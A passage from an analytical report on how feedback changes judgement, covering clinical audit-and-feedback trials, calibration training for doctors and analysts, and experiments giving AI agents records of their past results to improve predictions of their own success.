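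The results then have to reach clinicians, who have to understand them. More clinicians receive a report when it is emailed to them than when they have to look for it, and when a programme delivers feedback only at meetings, many are too busy to attend. One Danish prescriber learned of a problem with their prescribing but not which patients it concerned, so they could do nothing about it and were not even sure it was real.

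Many clinicians check the data before accepting them. A Californian physician received a report that 32 of his 91 diabetic patients had missing or poor test results. He went through the records and found six mistakes on the first two pages. Others reject a figure because it is based on too few patients. In one US programme, a participant complained that the number was "incredibly tiny" and that the patients might not be typical. Physicians who thought this way ignored the feedback, and they may have been right. Eight patients are poor evidence of a doctor's error rate, just as eight invoices are poor evidence of an AI agent's.

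Clinicians who accept the figure must still decide to act on it, and some of the Dutch participants chose not to because they thought the measure unimportant. Those who decide to act also need a plan, but in a Canadian programme on chronic disease, no participant reported using the feedback to set specific goals or plan how to reach them. Most just resolved to try harder at each visit. They could instead have set up reminders, or a system for finding patients who were due for a check. Brown and colleagues found that such organisational changes often improve care more than individual effort does, because they affect every patient. For example, storing a drug where nurses can reach it quickly makes every patient less likely to get it late.

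Finally, the new behaviour has to improve the result. Doctors in a US diabetes programme felt helpless when most patients on their lists could not reach the treatment targets despite everyone's best efforts. Figures can also improve without better care. Some clinicians altered the data or changed which patients were included, and others focused on the measured topic and neglected the rest of their work.

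### Adding suggested actions

The trial by de Vos and colleagues shows how several of these steps can fail together. They looked at two national standards. No more than 80% of a unit's beds should be in use during a shift, and there should be at least one nurse for every two patients. Control units received a standard report every quarter. The other units received more detailed reports every month, set up improvement teams and had two visits from the researchers.

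The richer feedback didn't help. In the units that received it, the share of shifts that met the bed standard fell from 50% to 48%, while in the control units it rose from 43% to 51%. The share that met the nursing standard fell from 76% to 70% in the units with richer feedback and rose from 74% to 75% in the control units. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

Of the 13 units that received the richer feedback, 12 planned to look into unusual occupancy figures and only two planned to change how they managed their beds. The units also had limited control over their results, because many admissions are emergencies and nurses are hard to recruit. Afterwards, the researchers suggested that the teams had not trusted the data enough, had no practical tools for making improvements and had too little time. Any of these explanations could be correct, and a single failed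 trial can't show which.

A later Dutch trial tested the idea about practical tools on pain management instead of staffing. In *Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox*, Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues (2019) gave 21 intensive care units an online dashboard of their results and a blank form for an action plan. Ten of these units, chosen at random, also received a toolbox with a list of possible obstacles to good pain management, suggested actions for each, and materials to help carry out those actions.

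The researchers counted a patient's pain management during a shift as adequate if staff measured the pain and found it acceptable, or found it unacceptable but recorded an acceptable score within an hour.

| Share of patients' shifts | Feedback only, before | Feedback only, after | With toolbox, before | With toolbox, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate pain management | 69.3% | 74.1% | 59.8% | 74.5% |
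| Staff measured pain | 79.3% | 82.7% | 67.5% | 83.1% |
| Acceptable pain, where staff measured it | 85.2% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Adequate pain management rose by almost 15 percentage points in units given the toolbox and by about 5 in units given feedback alone. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). It is also hard to interpret, because the toolbox units started almost 10 points lower and both groups finished at about 74%. Some of the extra gain may just be the weaker units catching up. Roos-Blom and colleagues reply that the difference at the start probably mattered little, because both groups still had plenty of room to improve at the end. That is a fair point, but the first improvements may well be the easiest, which would still have favoured the toolbox units.

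Nearly all the improvement came from measuring pain more often. Among the shifts in which staff in the toolbox units measured pain, the share with adequate management rose from 88.6% to 89.7%. So the trial is decent evidence that staff measured pain, or at least recorded it, more often, but little evidence that patients were in less pain.

The action plans help explain this. Gude, Roos-Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions*, classified all 234 actions that the units planned. Checking the data or exploring possible solutions made up 35% of the actions planned without the toolbox and 16% of those planned with it. Staff without the toolbox said they ran out of ideas, and eight of their 11 units planned to make an announcement at a staff meeting. Units with the toolbox planned a median of eight actions to change practice, compared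 with five for units without it, and were more likely to choose changes such as building reminders into the electronic record.

But both groups completed only about 60% of these actions. Staff in both were short of time and had competing work, such as introducing a new record system. Some of the toolbox's other suggestions might have reduced pain more directly, such as giving nurses more authority to prescribe pain medication, but no unit planned to do that. The toolbox apparently helped people decide what to do but didn't give them the time or authority to do it. An operator could help the invoice agent in a similar way by adding a specific action to the 6% figure, such as comparing the currency on each invoice with the one on the order, if the agent can see the orders.

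### What helpers do

Many programmes provide a person, instead of a list, to help recipients use their feedback. Recipients got such help in 104 of the trials in Cochrane's review, mostly from experts in the subject (50 trials), colleagues (31) or specialists in quality improvement (21). The helpers usually worked face to face, typically over about three sessions. The median time spent was two hours in the trials that recorded it.

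The helpers' roles varied. They chose the priorities for improvement in 43 trials, while the recipients chose them in 19. In 33 trials the helpers supplied the solutions, in 27 the recipients worked them out, and in 20 they did so together. The other reports are unclear on this. In 51 trials, it is also unclear whether anyone looked into why performance was poor. This matters because a solution can easily fail to address the cause. For example, teaching staff about pain scores won't help much if they already take the measurements but have no time to record them.

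Cochrane's finding that such help is associated with larger effects is therefore hard to apply. A hospital that wants to offer this help has to choose between an expert who tells doctors what to change and a colleague who helps them work it out for themselves, and the finding does not show which is better.

### Predictions and later explanations

Trials have tested few of these theories' predictions directly. Brown and colleagues note that only 20 of the 140 trials in Cochrane's 2012 review used a theory, and that those 20 drew on 18 different ones.

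The Dutch pain research is a good exception, because the researchers said in advance what they were testing. Its protocol, *Electronic audit and feedback intervention with action implementation toolbox*, distinguishes a gap between information and intention from a gap between intention and behaviour. The experiment on intentions examined the first gap, and the toolbox trial examined the second. The toolbox trial's result went in the predicted direction, but the trial had the weaknesses described above.

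Other attempts to show that action planning helps have failed. Gude and colleagues cite Feedback GAP, a 2013 trial that added goal-setting and action plans to feedback in primary care and did not show a benefit. That result also counts against Kluger and DeNisi's advice to combine feedback with goals, at least for clinicians. A worksheet may not be enough because clinicians still have to think of the solutions themselves. The toolbox trial gives this idea some support, since all its units had a blank action plan and those that also had suggested actions improved more. But that trial was in intensive care, and the explanation for Feedback GAP's failure in primary care was still made after the fact.

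Brown's theory has 42 high-confidence hypotheses and more than 200 others. Its developers based their confidence on the strength of the evidence from interviews and observation, not on measured effects. The reviewers found moderate or major limitations in 56 of the 65 papers. Several of the hypotheses agree with Cochrane's results, but those about the benefits of individual data and local champions agree mainly with comparisons between trials.

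Researchers have often used the theory to interpret programmes. Shuldiner and colleagues based their interviews with Ontario physicians on it, and *Opportunities to improve the impact of two national clinical audit programmes* uses the stages of the cycle in the same way. This is a sensible way to find out where a programme broke down, but it is a weak test of the theory, because interviewers who ask about each stage will tend to hear about problems at each stage.

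A theory with this many factors can explain almost any result. In the Chinese antibiotic programme, the doctors with the highest prescribing rates had to justify themselves to their colleagues, and the programme cut prescribing by 29 points. Both theories can explain this success. Brown's theory includes peer influence, and Kluger and DeNisi allow that attention to the self may help with simple tasks, which declining to prescribe an antibiotic arguably is. Both theories could also have explained a failure, because Brown and colleagues found that clinicians often reject feedback that seems meant to punish them, and Kluger and DeNisi expect threats to the self to make feedback less effective. A better test would be to hold the same monthly meetings in every hospital and randomly choose the hospitals in which the highest prescribers have to justify themselves.

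## Training doctors to judge the accuracy of their diagnoses

Researchers have tried to improve doctors' judgement of how likely a particular diagnosis is to be wrong, which an audit does not measure. They did this by showing doctors how their earlier diagnoses turned out.

### Confidence in easy and hard cases

In 2013, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 US general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received information in stages, as they would with a real patient: the history, the physical examination, general test results and finally the result of a definitive test. At each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones.

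If we read these ratings as 72% and 64%, the physicians were overconfident by 17 percentage points in the easier cases and by 58 points in the harder ones. A rating on a ten-point scale isn't quite a probability, but 6.4 is too high for a success rate of 6% on any plausible reading. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary practice, where doctors rarely see a series of cases that nearly all their colleagues would misdiagnose.

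Before seeing the definitive results, the physicians also said what further help they would want, such as tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. Those with higher confidence asked for fewer tests. In the harder cases, the physicians asked for more reference materials, but *Bold and Wrong*, from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, notes that they mostly did not seek more tests or consultations. This fits the idea that doctors get too little help with hard cases because they don't notice that the cases are hard. The link between confidence and tests is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a doctor whose confidence falls will order more tests.

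### Feedback on chest X-rays

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished the experiment. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options (a collapsed lung area, fluid around the lung, air around the lung, a tumour or nothing abnormal), and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. After each X-ray, one group saw the image again with no further information, another learned whether their diagnosis was right, and a third learned the correct diagnosis and how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

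| On the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Told right or wrong | Given an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average time per X-ray | 17 seconds | 15 seconds | 19 seconds |

R² measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Staal and colleagues plotted average accuracy against average confidence in each group and took a higher R² as a sign of better calibration. This differs from calibration as defined earlier, because R² would be 1 even if every intern were exactly 30 points too confident. It mainly measures whether the more accurate interns are also more confident. An intern deciding which X-rays to show a radiologist needs to be less sure of the ones they got wrong, and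 R² doesn't measure whether they were.

The differences in R² may also be due to chance. If each point on the graph is one intern, each group had about 40 points, and a rough test of the difference between 0.05 and 0.19 gives a p-value of nearly 0.3.

Staal and colleagues could not say whether the interns had become better at judging themselves or just better at reading X-rays. Interns who got no feedback were about 8 points overconfident (57% confidence and 49% accuracy). Among those who were told whether they were right or wrong, confidence and accuracy were within about a point of each other. Both had gone up, and the gap closed because accuracy had gone up more. An intern who always feels about 60% sure will look overconfident at 49% accuracy and well calibrated at 60%, even if they have learned nothing about their own reliability.

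The interns showed some signs of knowing how accurate they were. Average confidence was 6.8 among the best quarter, who got at least eight of the ten X-rays right, and 5.4 among the worst quarter, who got four or fewer right. But the best quarter were still underconfident and the worst quarter overconfident. Staal and colleagues point out that people's tendency to choose ratings near the middle of a scale would produce the same pattern.

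The time interns spent on the X-rays is the closest this experiment comes to measuring behaviour. Staal and colleagues had expected interns who learned only that they were wrong to become more careful and take longer over later X-rays, but the differences in time between the groups were not statistically significant.

R² improved only on the easy X-rays, where it was 0.06 without feedback and 0.22 with explanations. On the difficult ones it was 0.02 or less in every group. But only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult, so an intern's accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for R² to be very informative.

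### Feedback on harder cases

*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) had already tested feedback on a full set of harder cases. Sixty-nine doctors in their first year of general-practice training each diagnosed 12 written cases. After each case they rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and about half then saw the correct diagnosis next to their own. The cases covered 12 different conditions, from heart failure to scarlet fever, so learning the answer to one did little to help with the next. Any change in calibration is therefore unlikely to come from better diagnosis, which makes this a cleaner test of self-judgement than the X-rays.

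| | No feedback | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average diagnostic score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Confidence in correct diagnoses (1 to 9) | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Confidence in incorrect diagnoses (1 to 9) | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Overconfidence (−1 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.15 |

To calculate overconfidence, Kuhn and colleagues converted the ratings to 0, 0.5 or 1 and subtracted the diagnostic scores. The residents who received feedback were somewhat less overconfident, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). With so few residents, this is weak evidence that feedback has no effect. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about −0.03 to 0.17, so feedback might have removed most of the overconfidence or none of it.

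Kuhn and colleagues also measured the size of the gap between confidence and correctness in each case, ignoring its direction. It averaged 0.42 without feedback and 0.46 with it, again not a significant difference. I put less weight on this measure because it penalises doctors for being unsure even when their doubt is justified.

 A resident who has an even chance of being right in every case, and says so every time, is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.5.

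More worryingly, feedback lowered residents' confidence in their correct diagnoses by about 0.6 points on the nine-point scale, but in their incorrect ones by only about 0.2 (the table's middle rows). The gap in confidence between correct and incorrect diagnoses, which residents would need to pick out the doubtful cases, shrank from 1.2 points to 0.8. If residents order tests when they feel unsure, most of the extra tests would have gone to patients whose diagnosis was already right. This analysis is exploratory, because Kuhn and colleagues separated right from wrong diagnoses only after seeing the main results.

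Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) got a better result in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*. They had medical students and specialists diagnose three cases, and showed some of them the correct diagnoses. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without feedback. Both students and specialists were better calibrated if they had seen the correct diagnoses.

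Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because Nederhand's cases were easy. Someone who learns they got three easy cases right can simply be more confident from then on. If the next three cases are also easy, they will look well calibrated without having judged the accuracy of any individual diagnosis. Likewise, residents who learn they got several hard cases wrong may become less confident in all their diagnoses, including the correct ones. On this account, participants in both experiments learned roughly how often they were right and applied that rate to every case.

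Kuhn and colleagues also consider the explanation that residents needed feedback on the reasoning behind a diagnosis, as well as the final answer. Such feedback might help them notice signs that they are going wrong. This is plausible, but the interns who received explanations of their X-rays did no better on the difficult ones, though this is weak evidence because there were only two difficult X-rays.

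### Calibration training outside medicine

Psychologists have mostly trained calibration with general-knowledge questions. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people complete 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback on their calibration. Participants never learned the correct answer to any question, so they could not improve by learning facts. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

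Other experiments suggest that people adjust quickly. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) describes one in which participants answered 35 two-choice questions, and half of the participants learned how they had done on the first five. They had got only about half of those five right, no better than guessing. On the other 30 questions, they were less overconfident than the participants who received no feedback.

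The training carried over less well to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvements on several related tasks and none on two others.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) reports a second test of 15 of the trained people, given between three months and a year after their training. The test had 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. Twelve untrained people got 68% right with an average confidence of 74%, while the trained people were slightly underconfident, by two or three points. The typical gap between stated probabilities and results was about 7 points for the trained people and about 11 for the untrained. The trained people also said they were 100% sure less often (10% of answers, compared with 22%) and were right more often when they did (96%, compared with 85%).

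But the trained people were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easier and a harder half by how close the two numbers being compared were, for example the populations of two cities. Across all participants, 81% of answers to the easier half were right, compared with 58% for the harder half. Confidence that matched accuracy would have been about 24 points higher on the easier half. On average, untrained people raised their confidence by 37% of that amount and trained people by 30%, which was not a significant difference.

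This makes the trained group's good calibration harder to interpret. The test happened to be about as difficult as their training, with 67% of their answers right in both, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that this may just have been luck. The trained group was more overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones.

A third group consisted of eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They made 60% of the necessary adjustment for difficulty, but they were underconfident by about 7 points overall. Knowing that people tend to be overconfident apparently led them to overcorrect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think this happened because the group was determined not to be overconfident.

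*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports a similar result. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course includes repeated tests with feedback, and exercises such as assuming an answer is wrong and explaining why. The analysts did two tasks about city populations. In one, they judged statements true or false and gave their confidence. In the other, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number.

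With the ranges, the analysts started out overconfident and became much better calibrated. If Kelly and Mandel had used only that task, the course would have looked like a clear success. But with the true-or-false statements, the analysts started out underconfident and became more underconfident. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, without making them better at knowing when they were right. There was no control group, so practice or the choice of questions might explain some of the change, though it is hard to see why practice alone would lower confidence on a task where it was already too low.

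Improving discrimination may require a different kind of feedback. In an experiment published in 2000, feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence but didn't improve their discrimination. Feedback about the subject matter improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

### Better probabilities and the same prescriptions

Even doctors whose estimates improve may keep treating patients the same way. The best-known evidence comes from *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995), which studied doctors at two American student health services who saw patients with sore throats. Some of these patients have a streptococcal infection ("strep") that antibiotics can treat. The doctors in Pennsylvania received training in estimating the probability of strep, while those in Nebraska heard a standard lecture.

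Poses had developed this kind of training in earlier studies. *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990) describes a version with a one-hour lecture, three computer sessions with feedback on the doctors' judgements, and monthly reports of the percentage of throat cultures that were positive. Like an error rate, this percentage is only an average. The training improved 11 experienced physicians' predictions about simulated patients.

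In Pennsylvania, doctors overestimated the probability of strep much less after the training. Yet they prescribed antibiotics to 100 of 290 patients (34.5%) before the training and to 90 of 225 (40%) after it. In Nebraska, neither the estimates nor the prescribing changed much.

The increase in Pennsylvania could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 14, and it would be wider if it accounted for each doctor having seen many of the patients. Still, a large fall in prescribing is unlikely, although one might have expected it from doctors who had learned that strep was much rarer than they thought.

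One explanation is that the doctors' estimates were already on the right side of the threshold for treatment. Suppose a doctor thinks the benefit of treating a patient who has strep is four times the harm of treating one who doesn't. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, the doctor should prescribe when the probability of strep is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the training lowers the estimate for one patient from 80% to 40% and for another from 10% to 5%, the doctor should still prescribe for the first and not for the second.

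This can explain unchanged decisions for many patients, but it doesn't easily explain them across a whole clinic. With a 20% threshold, a doctor who halves every estimate should stop prescribing to patients whose estimates were between 20% and 40%. Prescribing would stay the same only if very few patients were in that range. The threshold also can't have been so low that almost any estimate justified a prescription, since most of the patients left without antibiotics.

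Another possibility is that the doctors didn't base their prescriptions on the probabilities they wrote down. A doctor might prescribe on seeing certain signs in the throat, and think of a number only when a researcher asks for one. Training could then correct the number without changing the habit. Poses and colleagues found some support for this, as the relationship between patients' clinical features and the doctors' treatment decisions hardly changed after the training. It's also possible that the habit was a good one. Doctors who said 60% may have been acting as if they knew the true figure was 20%, in which case the training only made their estimates match what they were already doing.

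Doctors' decisions follow their probability estimates fairly well in hypothetical cases. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (2020), general practitioners read about imaginary patients with sore throats. When they rated the probability of strep as low or medium, none chose to treat immediately. When they rated it as high, 28% of their decisions were to treat and most of the rest were to investigate further. But nobody asks doctors for an estimate in a clinic, and giving both an estimate and a decision for the same patient probably encouraged these doctors to make the two agree.

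The doctors might also have misjudged the effects of antibiotics. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a 2007 plan for a survey of Canadian physicians, proposes the hypothesis that doctors prescribe too many antibiotics for sore throats because they overestimate the benefit and underestimate the harm. The plan reports no results. If the hypothesis is right, training doctors to estimate the probability of disease would not correct either mistake.

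Doctors may treat a patient who is unlikely to have a disease because they overestimate its probability, rather than because they have a low threshold for treatment. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) reports that 71% of practitioners would treat a urinary tract infection after a positive test in a patient whose real chance of having one was 11% or less. Practitioners in this study greatly overestimated the probability of disease, so many of them probably thought the infection was likely. More accurate estimates might well change their treatment decisions.

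The study by Poses and colleagues is also less solid than its fame suggests. They reanalysed data from a trial designed for another purpose and compared patients seen before the training with different patients seen after it. If the later patients were sicker, an increase in prescribing could hide a real effect of the training. In a better test, researchers would ask each doctor, for each patient, how likely strep was and how likely it would have to be for them to prescribe. They could then count how often training moved an estimate across the doctor's threshold, and check whether the prescription changed when it did.

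### Forecasts for seriously ill patients

A much larger trial gave doctors the probabilities directly instead of training them to make better estimates. SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments) took place in American teaching hospitals, and its investigators wanted to spare dying patients treatment they would not have chosen. They first observed care without trying to change it. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes how they used data on 4,301 seriously ill adults in five hospitals to build a statistical model that estimates a patient's chance of surviving for up to 180 days.

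In the second phase, doctors in the intervention group received forecasts for their patients. Specially trained nurses also talked with patients, families and doctors about the patients' outlook and wishes. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, 1995) reports that none of this improved care or patients' outcomes. After adjustment, use of hospital resources was 5% higher in the intervention group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 12% higher.

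The doctors got forecasts and the nurses' help together, so the trial can't show what the forecasts would have done alone. This matters less because the intervention failed, which makes it unlikely that the forecasts had a large benefit, unless the nurses' help cancelled it out.

The forecasts may have added little to what doctors already knew. A specialist who sees dying patients every week probably has a fair idea of who is likely to survive, and a similar number from a computer gives no reason to act differently. In that case, the chain described earlier would have failed at its second link, because the forecasts would not have changed the doctors' estimates.

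The forecasts may also have been informative without calling for different treatment. A patient with a 50% chance of living another six months may reasonably want intensive care, and so may one with a 30% chance. A forecast would change the decision only if it were so low that the patient would prefer comfort to treatment, and many people who die in hospital may not get one that low until it is too late to matter. Lynn, Harrell and colleagues (1997), in *Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death*, used data from SUPPORT and another large study to question the common assumption that doctors can recognise when a patient is at the end of life.

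Connors concludes instead that better communication may not be enough to change established practices, and that "more proactive and forceful measures may be needed". Hospital treatment depends on routines, colleagues and families, and a doctor who accepts a gloomy forecast still has to start a difficult conversation. The trial's overall result fits this explanation and the other two equally well. Choosing between them would require knowing what each doctor believed before seeing the forecast, and how low the chance of survival would have to be for the patient to want treatment to stop.

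## Showing an AI agent its own successes and failures

An operator can show an AI agent its successes and failures by leaving its earlier jobs and their outcomes in the text it reads. So far, some models take on less work after seeing themselves fail, but there is little sign that they get better at predicting which jobs they will fail. Doctors who saw how their diagnoses turned out responded similarly. They mostly adjusted their overall confidence and got little better at identifying the doubtful cases.

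### Nine contracts in a row

In the most direct test, Barkan and colleagues offered models programming jobs with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They took 271 Python tasks that every model in the original test had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They arranged these into 512 sequences of nine, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all the jobs were within a model's ability. A model that accepted every job or declined every job would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per job offered.

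For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code passed the tests. If it declined, it never found out whether it would have succeeded.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, reaching that share by the fifth contract, and earned more as a result. GPT 4.5 and other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT 4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost its initial rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average estimate of its chances of success fell to 50%, even though each could do only half of the jobs.

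The experiment made it fairly easy for the models to learn caution. Barkan and colleagues instructed them to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The models had these instructions from the first contract, so the instructions alone can't explain why Sonnet 3.5 changed later, but the record of successes and failures might have had less effect without them. Failures were also frequent, so even a short record was informative. A model that accepted its first four contracts would see at least one failure in 94% of the sequences.

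### Greater caution with the same judgement

Sonnet 3.5 earned more even though its AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose a model earns $1 for each job it completes, loses $1 for each job it fails, and accepts a job only if its confidence is at least 80%. Out of ten jobs, it gives five a 95% chance of success and can do three of them. It gives the other five an 85% chance and can do two of them. It accepts all ten and breaks even. After a few failures, it lowers every estimate by 10 points. Only the first five jobs now reach 80%, so it accepts just those and makes $1 by being more cautious. But it is no better at telling which jobs it can do, because the order of the jobs hasn't changed and AUROC is still 0.6. It is also still 30 points overconfident, since its average confidence across the ten jobs is 80% and it can do only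 half of them.

This works only because the model could already tell, slightly better than chance, which jobs it could do. If its confidence had been unrelated to its ability, about half of the jobs it accepted would have failed however few it took, and its profit would have stayed around zero. Caution can also reduce profit. If nine of the ten jobs had been within the model's ability, accepting them all would have earned $8, while accepting only five would have earned at most $5.

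Barkan and colleagues found signs that the models behaved like the one in this example. With $1 at stake either way, a model that maximized average profit would accept any job with a better than even chance of success. The researchers estimated the cut-off each model used and found that all were risk-averse, meaning they required better odds than that. Most decisions were consistent with these cut-offs. With a demanding cut-off, a small drop in confidence can turn many acceptances into refusals, as happened with Sonnet 3.5.

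The evidence that the models' decisions were rational is weaker than it sounds, though. The models gave their estimate and their decision in a single line, which probably encouraged them to make the two agree. The same may be true of the general practitioners who judged imaginary cases of sore throat. Barkan and colleagues also report that every model acted as if it preferred more money to less, but their calculation would give that result for any cut-off between 0% and 100%.

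The newest models in the experiment were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both ran with reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve the task before estimating their chances. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the contract experiment using those models.

### Confidence during a long task

During a long job, an agent also builds up a record of what it has tried and what went wrong. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks, each of which was to fix a bug in a software project. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one they estimated their chance of succeeding.

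All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their discrimination fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

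With newer models, confidence fell as the work progressed instead of rising, but it was hardly more informative. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks. When an agent was a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a task, they asked the same model to estimate the agent's chance of success from its work so far. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5.

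Confidence fell about as much on jobs that succeeded as on jobs that failed, so a drop in confidence was not a reliable sign that an agent should stop or ask for help. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). It ended up 10 points below Claude's true success rate of 27%, and Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although it was still 45 points overconfident. These AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks.

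The doubt also disappeared when the models reviewed finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave completed fixes a 73% chance of being correct on average, but only 35% were. Kaddour and colleagues got lower estimates by asking the models to look for bugs. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad fixes, so the request didn't help it find the bad ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for the bad fixes, though the difference could be due to chance.

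Other recent models are also overconfident before they start work. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 percentage points, and that Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did so by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model in the comparison lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell.

### A record of past confidence

The contract experiment showed models whether they had succeeded, but left them to work out how far off their confidence had been. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) worked this out for them. Models played a calibration game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating their confidence in each answer. A model that said 90% gained 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. At 99%, it gained 60 or lost 187.

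This scoring rule rewards honest estimates. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains about 12 points per question on average if it says 60%, and loses about 2 if it says 90%. After the game, the model answered questions on other subjects, and before each one it read a record of every round. The record included the model's running accuracy, its average confidence and a label such as "overconfident".

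Fang and colleagues tested the record and an instruction to think step by step, both separately and together. The table gives averages for four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini) on three sets of questions. To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band.

| | Neither | Record only | Step-by-step only | Both |
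| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 63.5% | 62.6% | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| Calibration error (percentage points) | 31.1 | 27.9 | 16.6 | 13.0 |
| AUROC | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.677 |

The record reduced the calibration error by 3 or 4 points, whether or not the models also reasoned step by step. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning, much of it because the models got more questions right. On school maths problems, reasoning alone raised Llama's accuracy from 13% to 85%. As with the interns' chest X-rays, more correct answers can make calibration look better even if self-judgement hasn't improved.

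On its own, the record improved discrimination (AUROC) for Llama and Gemma but worsened it for o3-mini and gpt-oss, which had discriminated best to begin with. A record of ten rounds worked about as well as one of 50. That makes sense if the models were learning only that they tend to be too confident, which a few examples can show.

The exact scores seem to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule with equal rewards and penalties. Under that rule, a model with any chance above 50% of being right scores best by claiming the highest confidence allowed, so the rule doesn't reward honesty, though they describe it as doing so. Yet the calibration error was only about 1 point worse on average. The models may have been responding mainly to the visible gap between their confidence and their results, or simply to the word "overconfident".

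All four models are now old or small. The experiment measured only confidence and accuracy, not whether a model that read its record would decline more questions or check more answers.

### What a record can add to a model's own judgement

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found almost no evidence that language models judge their own answers better than another model can. A model with that advantage, like a person who can feel their own uncertainty, might gain little from a record of its results. They trained two large models to predict, from an exam question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' work, probably because it knew more of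 the right answers.

Past results were much more useful. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on answers from eight models, each marked right or wrong. It predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. An operator willing to accept a 5% error rate could use 30% more of Llama's answers by relying on the small model's predictions. The small model also gave well-calibrated estimates for a model that wasn't among the eight. It transferred less well to a different set of questions, and needed some marked examples from that set to become well calibrated on it.

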